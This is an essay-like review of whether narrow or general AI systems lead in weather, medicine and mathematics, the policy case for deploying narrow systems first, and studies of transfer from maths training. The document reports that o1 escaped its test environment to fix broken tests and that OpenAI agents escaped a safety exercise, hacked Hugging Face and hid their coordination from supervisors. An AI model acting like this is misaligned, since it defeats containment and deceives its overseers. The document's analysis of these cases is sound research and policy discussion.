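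Weather forecasting is another success for purpose-built systems. Conventional forecasts, which solve the equations of physics, take hours on a supercomputer. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, which learned from 39 years of past weather instead. GraphCast takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the next starting point. Forty of these steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip.

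GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures covering different weather quantities, altitudes and forecast lengths. The European Centre began running its own AI system regularly in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. GraphCast still depended on conventional forecasting methods. The historical record it learned from combines observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps, and a similar process supplies the starting point for each new forecast.

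Broad training can help within a field like this. Microsoft researchers trained a model called Aurora on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned separate versions to forecast air pollution, ocean waves, the paths of tropical cyclones and detailed local weather. In 2025 they reported that it outperformed existing operational forecasts in all four areas. Similarly, LeCun recommends that scientists train a generic model on data from many sources, then adapt it to a particular experiment that has little data. Aurora is broad for a weather model, but it can't do tasks outside its field.

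### Medical questions, where general models caught up

Most medical language models are general models with extra medical training, so the question here is how much that training adds.

In 2023 many researchers assumed that a general model needed specialist training to excel in a specialist field. Microsoft's *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) tested this with GPT-4, which had no special medical training. With carefully designed prompts alone, GPT-4 beat Google's specialist model Med-PaLM 2 by a large margin on medical question-answering, using about a tenth as many model calls. The same approach worked on exams in law, accounting and electrical engineering.

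Specialised systems still led on some tasks. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 71.3 on identifying disease names in text, against 90.0 for the best specialised system. It also found that medical models consistently beat general LLaMA-2 models of similar size on clinical reasoning. The benefit of specialising is less clear with newer models. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested several medical models against the general models they came from, using questions about biomedical articles, and found a statistically significant difference in only one pair.

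Size now seems to matter more than medical training. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test designed to exclude questions that models had seen in training, the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above every medical model. MedGemma 27B, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash. *From Small to Large* (November 2026) reported that MedGemma 27B beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, on medical questions. Extra medical training can therefore make a small model as good as a larger one without making it as good as the best.

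Two studies of OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions using the medical literature, reached opposite conclusions. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with general models. *Nature Medicine* published an updated version of the study, with newer models, in June 2026. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini got 97.4% of medical licensing questions right and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

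General models may have seen answers to these public benchmarks in training. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer wrote that the first version had "fundamental flaws". Spichak (2026) explains in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the researchers responded by adding 100 questions from real doctors and asking 12 doctors to score the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The general models won again. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which they denied.

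*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written each answer. They preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and the rest were ties.

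This study has problems too. OpenEvidence ran the survey and collected the data, though the researchers do not work for the company and wrote the analysis plan in advance. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 invited doctors completed the survey. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little guidance on how to answer a doctor.

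Each kind of tool did better on questions that doctors had originally asked that kind of tool. The 100 questions in the *Nature Medicine* study, where general models won, came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Doctors may use the two kinds of tool for different things. Adam Rodman, a doctor who took part in neither study, told Spichak that OpenEvidence was good for looking up a drug dose, but a general model was better for a second opinion on a tricky case.

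The origin of the questions can't fully explain the different results, because OpenEvidence lost on HealthBench in one study and won on it in the other. The first study used AI judges, while Feng and colleagues asked doctors to choose between two answers. They also had AI models make the same choices on the OpenEvidence questions, and the models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best. The scoring method may therefore matter more than whether the judge is a person.

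Most likely, general models have caught up in medical knowledge, but a specialised product can still be better at giving doctors the sources and detail they want. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

### Mathematics, where a specialist led for about a year

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem.

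AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Its developers used a version of Gemini to translate many ordinary problems into Lean, and AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove them. It then trained on the proofs that passed the check. During the contest it also practised on variations of the problems it was working on. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had nine hours.

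In July 2025 a version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold. Both read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limits. Google had trained its model further in mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions, so it was an adapted general model. By 2026 general models had also solved open research problems.

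The specialised work had contributed to this. AlphaProof showed how far practice with automatic checks could go in mathematics. It led for a time, but its advantage did not depend on being specialised, because general models can practise in the same way.

### MAI-DxO, an application built on general models

The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) shows even more directly how an application can come after general ability. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes its development at Microsoft, which has its own reasons for preferring specific domains.

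Researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test that resembles real diagnosis. A doctor or AI first sees a few sentences, such as a patient's age and main symptoms, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only the findings that the doctor or AI requests. If they order a test that is not in the original article, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model judges the final diagnosis, and the system adds up the price of the tests and $300 for each doctor's visit.

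MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures around an existing general model. The model plays five doctors:

- One keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities.
- One chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them.
- One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- One objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- One checks for errors and inconsistencies.

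They debate after each new finding and agree on what to do next. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and reached the right answer for $795.

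| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison with doctors is the least reliable part. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical information, partly because the original cases are online. Doctors at work can look things up and ask a colleague. The doctors in the study also attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the table's AI figures cover all 304. The AI systems did somewhat better on those 56 than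 on the full set, so this difference did not favour the AI systems. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

None of the patients was healthy or had a minor complaint, so the test can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who did not have one. A system that did well on these cases might order far too many tests in an ordinary clinic.

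Comparing the AI systems with each other is more informative. The best version of MAI-DxO was about 66 percentage points more accurate than the doctors, but o3 alone was already about 59 points ahead of them. OpenAI had built o3 as a general reasoning model, so most of the diagnostic ability existed before Microsoft added anything. Microsoft mainly made diagnosis cheaper. With a limited budget, MAI-DxO matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost.

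Nori and colleagues developed the system mostly with GPT-4.1, then tested it with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 points and helped weaker models most. With o3 and no budget limit, the 3.3-point gain was not statistically significant, though combining several panels produced a significant gain. Stronger models seem to need less help with reasoning, and this kind of medical engineering may add less accuracy as models improve.

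MAI-DxO therefore gives little support to the idea that medical applications build general intelligence. It is strong evidence that general progress improves medical applications, since a better general model immediately made a better diagnostic system. Its debate between assigned roles is not specific to medicine, so it could still be useful elsewhere, which would be a small example of applied work producing a reusable technique.

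### What separates the two groups

The type of data explains much of the pattern. General language models learn mainly from text, and people have written a great deal about medicine and mathematics. AlphaFold and GraphCast learned from measurements of molecules and the atmosphere, arranged in forms that suit a purpose-built network. Meteorology textbooks would teach a model why storms form, but not how today's pressure readings will change over the next few days.

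A general model does not always beat specialised systems, even when the task involves only text. GPT-4 did poorly on disease names, a task for which the specialised systems had trained on examples that people labelled by particular rules about, for example, where a disease's name begins and ends. A model can have learned a lot about diseases without having learned those rules.

Automatic checks and simulators let a system practise far more than human examples would allow, which gave AlphaProof its early lead. But a proof checker works equally well for a general model. In weather forecasting, every prediction can be checked by waiting, and purpose-built systems still dominate. Having automatic checks therefore seems to determine how quickly AI improves at a task more than which kind of AI ends up ahead. Medicine has fewer reliable checks, which is partly why researchers could disagree so completely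 about OpenEvidence.

Cost per use favours narrow systems when someone needs a huge number of predictions, each worth little. A forecasting centre may want fifty slightly different forecasts several times a day, and a small, fast model makes this affordable. A clinic with one modest computer could also prefer a small medical model to a much larger general one. But the cost of computing hardly matters in difficult diagnosis, where MAI-DxO used about $0.15 of computing per case while the tests cost thousands of dollars.

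Narrow systems could lose some of their advantage from data if developers train general models on large amounts of scientific measurement, and cheaper computing would weaken the case for small models. A general model can also run a specialised program as a tool, as Nilsson expected. For example, a chemist could ask a general model for a protein's shape and get an answer that AlphaFold computed.

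## The case for deploying narrow systems first, and the case against

Even where a general model does a job as well as a narrow system, a hospital or a government may have good reasons to choose the narrow one. Supporters of deploying narrow systems first argue that these systems are easier to control, can help people now, and let institutions learn how to manage AI. These reasons support different policies. Supporters who mainly want help now may accept companies building general systems at the same time, but those who worry about control may want to stop them.

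### Why a bounded system should be easier to control

Mustafa Suleyman argued for keeping AI under control in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), as he launched a superintelligence team at Microsoft. He writes that if a superintelligence keeps improving itself, every company and government that has one will have to contain it and keep it friendly forever, and that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to this problem. He proposes building systems that each excel in a particular field and have limited autonomy, and expects these to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". In his newspaper version, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he says more bluntly that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence".

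In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre gives a reason to expect narrow systems to be easier to test than general ones. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. A chess program may make moves that no person could predict, but it will only ever play chess, so its testers know what kind of behaviour to look for. GPT-4 learned to produce text and picked up many abilities that its developers neither predicted nor intended, and it is hard to test for abilities that nobody knows about.

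Suleyman's examples don't fit his argument very well. The first is a very broad product, an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported. His example of progress in medicine is MAI-DxO, which runs on other companies' general models. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that he also planned to build frontier models, meaning general models among the most capable in the world. His plan therefore looks more like building general systems and limiting their use than like building a set of narrow ones.

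Those limits might still be worth having. According to Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025), Microsoft intended to put human control ahead of maximum capability. But Suleyman admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and his only solution is to ask companies and governments to coordinate.

### Many services instead of a single agent

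Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, proposed a more detailed alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He started from the fact that AI developers build systems that perform tasks, or services. Earlier writers on superintelligence had usually imagined a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become smarter.

His slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set out the reasoning. AI will automate more and more human tasks. Research and development is a bundle of tasks, so AI will increasingly automate the development of AI. If a collection of AI services includes building new services on request, it could eventually cover any task. The collection would then have general intelligence, even if no single system in it did.

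Under Drexler's proposal, a hospital that wanted a better schedule for its operating theatres would ask a development service for a scheduling program, rather than ask a superintelligent agent to learn the job and take it over. The service would build and test the program but never run the hospital. The program would make schedules and do nothing else, so it would never redesign itself.

This separation lets people limit each part's size, the information it receives and what it remembers between tasks, and test each part on its own. Drexler also argues that training a system harder on a bounded task makes it more focused, because everything else wastes resources. On his account, a well-optimised part would have no capacity left to plan world domination.

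People could also use independently built systems to check each other. If two checkers each miss one dangerous plan in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only one in a hundred. But if they miss the same plans, the second checker adds nothing. This is a problem if most services run on a few general models, since different models often failed the same questions in Google's exam.

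Drexler's services can draw on broad knowledge. A translation program, for example, may need a lot of information about the world to translate well, but it only translates. Many adapted general models would therefore qualify as services if their developers restricted them to a bounded task.

The proposal poses a problem for people who want narrow systems because they fear general ones. Drexler accepts that services able to build almost any AI would make a dangerous agent easier to create. He answers that the world would by then have very capable security services to protect it.

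Drexler presented the framework mostly as a description of where AI was going and partly as a recommendation. The description has been only partly accurate. Companies still mostly train a model, then release a fixed version of it, as he expected. But he also thought there would be little practical incentive to build general agents, and by 2026 the leading companies were selling them. If the market does not produce bounded services on its own, someone has to require them.

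### Making developers pay for the riskiest combination

Aguirre would use the law to do this. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the systems caused even if the developers were not careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, that it used relatively little computation, or that it is safe and controllable.

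He would add licensing rules that grow stricter as a system becomes strong in more of the three properties:

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus features such as a permanent off switch |
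| Any model above the computing caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps would start at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model. Countries could lift them by international agreement.

Some of Aguirre's classifications are debatable. He counts AlphaFold as intelligent but not general, which seems right. He counts MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and many video games, as both intelligent and general. But its developers trained a separate copy for each game. In Chollet's terms, the learning algorithm was fairly general but each trained copy was narrow, so the classification depends on which of them a regulator examines.

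### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A tool in this sense works out which action would best achieve a goal and displays the answer, while an agent also carries out the action.

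In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. People would rather arrive at their destination than receive good directions to it, and waiting for a person to approve each step slows everything down. In share trading, as in AI research, the human part of the work limits how much a faster program can help, and a rival that removes the human reviewer avoids that limit.

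People who review a program's choices can introduce errors of their own, as happened in chess. In early contests between teams that combined people and programs, the people chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up. Similarly, medical researchers who can adjust a trial as results come in often learn more from the same number of patients than those who must follow a fixed plan. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

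This second reason supports a weaker conclusion than Gwern draws. Gwern counts attention as a kind of action because the model chooses which parts of its input to focus on. But this choice doesn't make a translation program more dangerous or give it the power to move money or send emails. Good systems may need to make many internal choices without needing much power over the outside world.

The economic reason is stronger, but its strength varies by field. A trader may gain a lot from saving a thousandth of a second. If a laboratory test takes a day and a doctor needs one minute to approve it, removing the doctor saves less than 0.1% of the time, although it also saves some of the doctor's pay. Drexler similarly argues that speed matters less in big strategic decisions, where people have time to evaluate advice. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread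 of agents. Strict liability would add to that fear by making developers pay for the disasters.

A tool could also lead to an agent without anyone planning it. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of an owner who asks a tool for the best plan using the resources they have. Those resources include the AI, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. The owner can refuse, but only after noticing that the plan does this.

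The website for If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, has a page called *Aren't AIs just tools?* It argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

This seems to contradict Drexler's claim that harder training makes a system more focused, but the two claims may apply to different kinds of training. AlphaFold's developers trained it intensively on one bounded problem, and it has shown no tendency to do anything else. Developers train general models on many kinds of hard problems, and a habit of finding ways around obstacles helps with many of them. If this explains the difference, it is a good reason to prefer systems trained for a narrow task from the start.

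In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they tried to hide their coordination and acknowledged to each other that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. This also supports deploying narrow systems first, since a protein predictor could not have done it. The agents were supposed to be contained, so the incident is also a warning against relying on limits around a general model, as Suleyman's companion would require.

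### The dangers and costs of narrow systems

Narrow systems can do fewer kinds of harm, but the harm can still be severe. In 2022 researchers showed that AI designed to discover medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. Aguirre acknowledges this problem and suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and passive.

Useful narrow tools can also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models that are good at planning could give a sudden boost to later agents that can use them. It suggests that speeding up research on agents and slowing down planning tools might be better, so that agents arrive while there is less for them to exploit. By 2026 this advice had little practical use, because companies were building agents directly out of language models. The worry still applies to any policy of building powerful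 tools that depends on nobody connecting them to an agent.

Because each one needs its own data, tests and maintenance, separate systems can also cost more, especially when their tasks have a lot in common. Aguirre concedes that a system made of many understandable parts may take more engineering than one enormous network. He hopes caps on computation would make the safer design the more practical one. The caps might work, but partly by making the alternative unavailable, and users would bear some of the cost.

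### Help now, and the cost of waiting

The benefit argument doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. A clinic with no radiologist needs someone or something to read its X-rays this year. A later section covers trials that measure how often narrow programs do this kind of work well.

Aguirre thinks the same is true of most scientific progress. He argues that we already have physicists and biologists, and that they need better tools. AlphaFold, one of the most useful of these tools, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. Suleyman similarly hopes that his approach will deliver almost all the benefits of AI without the most extreme risks. Neither measures how much of the benefit would be lost.

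Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that existing models were enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. But Webb was talking about GPT-4 and Claude, which are general models. If he was right, this is a reason to stop at the general models people already have, and it is only weak evidence of what narrow systems could do alone.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He meant an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including designing and directing experiments, not just analysing data. Anthropic sells general models, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but it is a serious objection to deploying narrow systems first. If the shortage is of good scientists rather than good tools,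 narrow systems will miss most of the gain.

Aguirre admits that slower cures would be "a real cost", but argues that waiting keeps the choice open. People can still build general intelligence later, once they know how to do it safely, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. That holds for humanity as a whole, though people who die in the meantime cannot benefit from cures that come later.

About 60 million people die each year. If general AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths than deploying it immediately. With about 8 billion people alive, a rough calculation suggests that a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion). That is a small reduction, so anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously can justify some delay. But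 the delay has to make people safer, for example by giving researchers time to solve safety problems. A delay that only lets a less careful developer catch up could increase the risk of extinction as well as the number of preventable deaths.

Deploying narrow systems first makes waiting less harmful, because they can prevent some of those deaths in the meantime. It is probably the best way to combine the benefit argument with the safety argument.

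### What institutions can learn from limited use

Hospitals, insurers and regulators have to learn how to test and supervise AI, and it is safer to learn on systems whose failures are small. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner and find that its X-ray program has become less accurate. The staff would learn to check for this, and the regulator would learn to ask for a new test whenever equipment changes. Drexler expected the gradual growth of AI services to provide experience with AI behaviour that was "problematic (yet not catastrophic)", and thought developers should adjust their controls as they learned.

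OpenAI has used a similar argument for a different policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable general models so that society can adapt and the company can learn from how people use each one. In 2019, it released GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, smallest first, and watched for misuse. The staged release limited how capable the available model was, but not what people could use it for.

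Iterative deployment gives people useful experience with the kind of system that worries them most. Millions of users will also find uses and failures that no company would have thought of. But the possible harm is much harder to bound. Aguirre warns that a capability is very hard to withdraw once it has spread, and that a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under great pressure to release it. Releasing a model to the public in stages also doesn't protect against accidents during testing, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

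The learning argument for narrow systems has the opposite weakness, since its lessons may not carry over to more general systems. Regulators can learn from X-ray programs how to run audits, collect accident reports and decide who pays for accidents, but not how to detect agents that hide their coordination. Like the path claim, this argument depends on transfer, but of lessons about supervision rather than skills.

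Institutions may also learn too slowly. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law, by Aguirre's count, while companies release new models every few months. A reasonable compromise would be to allow general models in one field at a time, with a person approving important actions. Regulators would then see some of the failures that matter, and fewer people would be exposed to them.

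### Three ways to draw the line

Any rule that favours narrow systems has to define them. MAI-DxO is a useful test case because Suleyman offers it as an example of the narrower AI he wants, but it uses a general model, such as OpenAI's o3, with instructions for diagnosis.

A regulator could separate narrow systems from general ones by the tasks they perform. MAI-DxO looks narrow by this test because it does only diagnosis, but the model inside it, o3, can also write software and discuss novels, and an engineer could give it those jobs by replacing the instructions. Aguirre's definition of "narrow" requires that developers designed and trained the system specifically for a fixed and limited range of tasks. AlphaFold would meet this definition, but MAI-DxO would not, because OpenAI trained o3 for far more than diagnosis.

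MAI-DxO's autonomy depends on how people set it up. In Microsoft's experiment, it worked without a person approving each step, but in a clinic it could suggest tests for a doctor to order. Autonomy is therefore a good basis for rules about use, because a health authority can require a doctor's signature, but it is a poor basis for rules about development, since Aguirre also counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so.

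Training compute, the total number of operations used in training, is easier to measure. Aguirre counts the training of every model that a system relies on. Otherwise MAI-DxO might score zero, because Microsoft's instructions add no training. By his count, MAI-DxO has the same total as o3, which was below his proposed cap of 10²⁷ operations. The cap would allow MAI-DxO, but it would also allow o3 to be used for any other purpose.

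Aguirre's method of counting creates a difficulty for small systems made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large general model to produce the training examples for a small model that does a single job. The method includes the large model's training in the small model's total, so a system that is narrow by any ordinary standard could count as a very large one. Distillation also requires the general model to exist first, which reverses the order that the narrow-first claim recommends.

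A fixed cap also becomes less effective over time. Aguirre cites research showing that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at the same rate, then after five years a developer could match a 10²⁷-operation model with about 10²⁵ operations (10²⁷ ÷ 2.5⁵). Aguirre accepts that regulators would have to lower the cap or replace it with tests of what systems can do.

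None of the three tests separates narrow from general systems by itself, but a regulator can use training compute to choose which models to examine, tests of ability to find dangers, and rules about autonomy to govern use. The hardest cases are general models adapted for particular tasks, which now do much of the practical work in medicine and programming. A policy could not allow these products without also allowing the general models they are built on.

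### The 2026 proposals in Congress

American lawmakers have tried several of these approaches. A draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office distinguishes systems by task. Its definition of an AI chatbot excludes services that give only limited replies and are "unable to respond" on topics outside "a narrow specified purpose". Because the service must be "unable" to respond, a general model that a hospital has told to discuss only appointments would probably not qualify for the exclusion if a patient could talk it into writing a poem.

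A March 2026 draft from Senator Sanders's office would stop the construction of new AI data centres. Restricting hardware avoids the need to define narrow systems, but the resulting shortage of computing power could affect weather models as well as general agents.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning AI systems based on the breadth of their abilities. The summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law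 could face up to 20 years in prison.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The ban would clearly not cover AlphaFold, which is too narrow, but it might cover MAI-DxO because of the bill's wording about easy modification.

The word "match" also makes the ban much wider than its name suggests, since superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people. Sanders announced the plan on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as the likely onset of AGI. If a court agreed with Chen and colleagues that language models already have human-level intelligence, the ban would cover models that people use every day, and the new department would have to supervise the destruction of those models.

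The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design chemical weapons, to deceive people or to modify its own functions. This ban could apply to narrow systems. It might cover a chemistry program that could design poisons, which seems sensible given the 2022 result. On a broad reading, it might also cover a poker program, because playing poker well involves bluffing.

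Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar said that some opponents, including people in the industry, objected to a pause in the United States without an international agreement. Suleyman left the same problem unsolved. Under the bill, the new department would seek such agreements, but the week Sanders and Casar unveiled it, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

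## Whether training on one practical task improves performance on others

People who expect practical skills to add up to general intelligence assume that narrow training produces broad ability. A law that allows narrow training but bans broad ability is based on the opposite assumption. Researchers can test this question more directly than any other in the dispute, by training a model on one kind of task and measuring how its performance on others changes.

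### How researchers measure transfer

Suppose a model scores 40 on a maths test and 50 on a law test. Its developers train it further on maths problems alone, and it then scores 60 on maths and 55 on law. It has gained 50% on maths (20 ÷ 40) and 10% on law (5 ÷ 50). Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, divide the second gain by the first and call the result the Transferability Index:

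index = (average percentage gain on other tasks ÷ average percentage gain on maths) × 100

In this example the index is 20. If the law score had fallen to 45, the index would be −20, which is negative transfer.

The index can mislead when the starting score is low. A rise from 10 to 15 on the law test is also five points, but it is a 50% gain and would put the index at 100. The index also doesn't measure whether maths was a good way to learn law. If the same amount of practice on legal questions would have added 20 points, a company that wanted a legal product should have trained on law. The five points would still matter to someone who wants to know whether maths practice builds general ability.

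In an early test in 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere examined whether including computer code in a language model's training text improves its reasoning in ordinary language, as many developers then believed. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Code improved this reasoning by up to 8.2%, which would raise a score of 40 to about 43, and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%. It improved coding about 12-fold. This modestly supports the idea that coding is the root problem, but the models were small and only read code. They did not practise writing programs that worked.

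### What maths training does to other skills

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that were good at maths, and found that the gains of most had not carried over to other fields. The models differed in size, design and training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems in different ways.

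The researchers fine-tuned one copy on a larger model's solutions to the problems, keeping only those with the right final answer. They trained another copy with RL, rewarding it when its own solutions reached the right final answer. They then gave all the copies four tests in each of three groups. The "other reasoning" tests covered science, programming, planning and medical questions, and the everyday language tests included answering questions in a conversation and following instructions.

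| Average score | Before training | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Everyday language | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both copies got much better at maths, but the fine-tuned copy's score on everyday language fell by more than half. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the RL copy's rose slightly to 70.0. On programming, the RL copy's score rose from 29.7 to 40.6, while the fine-tuned copy's fell to 21.9. The path claim depends on gains like the RL copy's, where practising maths makes a model better at programming.

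The RL copy's gain on other reasoning probably overstates how much its reasoning improved. About two-thirds of the gain came from a single planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both copies scored above 65. Two very different methods produced this large jump, most likely because the original model did not yet give its answers in the form the test expected. Without that test, RL still produced substantial transfer, raising the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while fine-tuning raised it only to 37.5.

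The experiment also shows that the index can be misleading. A third copy, trained on shorter solutions without long reasoning, has an index of −250 for everyday language, against −41 for the fine-tuned copy in the table. Yet it kept more of its everyday language ability than the fine-tuned copy did, with an average of 29.0. Its index is so low because the index divides the loss in everyday language by the gain in maths, and this copy had barely improved at maths.

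The two methods probably have different effects because fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce someone else's solution word by word, including habits of style that have nothing to do with maths, while RL only makes the model's own successful attempts more likely. Huan and colleagues found that RL mainly changed how likely the model was to use logical words such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning changed the likelihood of many words unrelated to the task.

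The researchers also measured how much training had shifted the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it reads a question. On maths, the average shift was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for fine-tuning. On everyday language, the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2, but the two copies' scores differed by 32 points. The size of the shift therefore can't fully explain the difference in scores.

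### Memorising and generalising

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller step, whether a model can cope when the rules of a familiar task change. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on worked examples. In their card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

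The training rule counts a queen as 10, so a queen, a 4, a 3 and a 2 can make 24 as 10 + 4 × 3 + 2. If the queen counts as 12 instead, a model that has memorised this pattern will get 26, but one that has learned to do the arithmetic can find 12 × 2 × (4 − 3) = 24.

In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "right". The tasks came in text and picture versions, and these are the results under the changed rules:

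| Task | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
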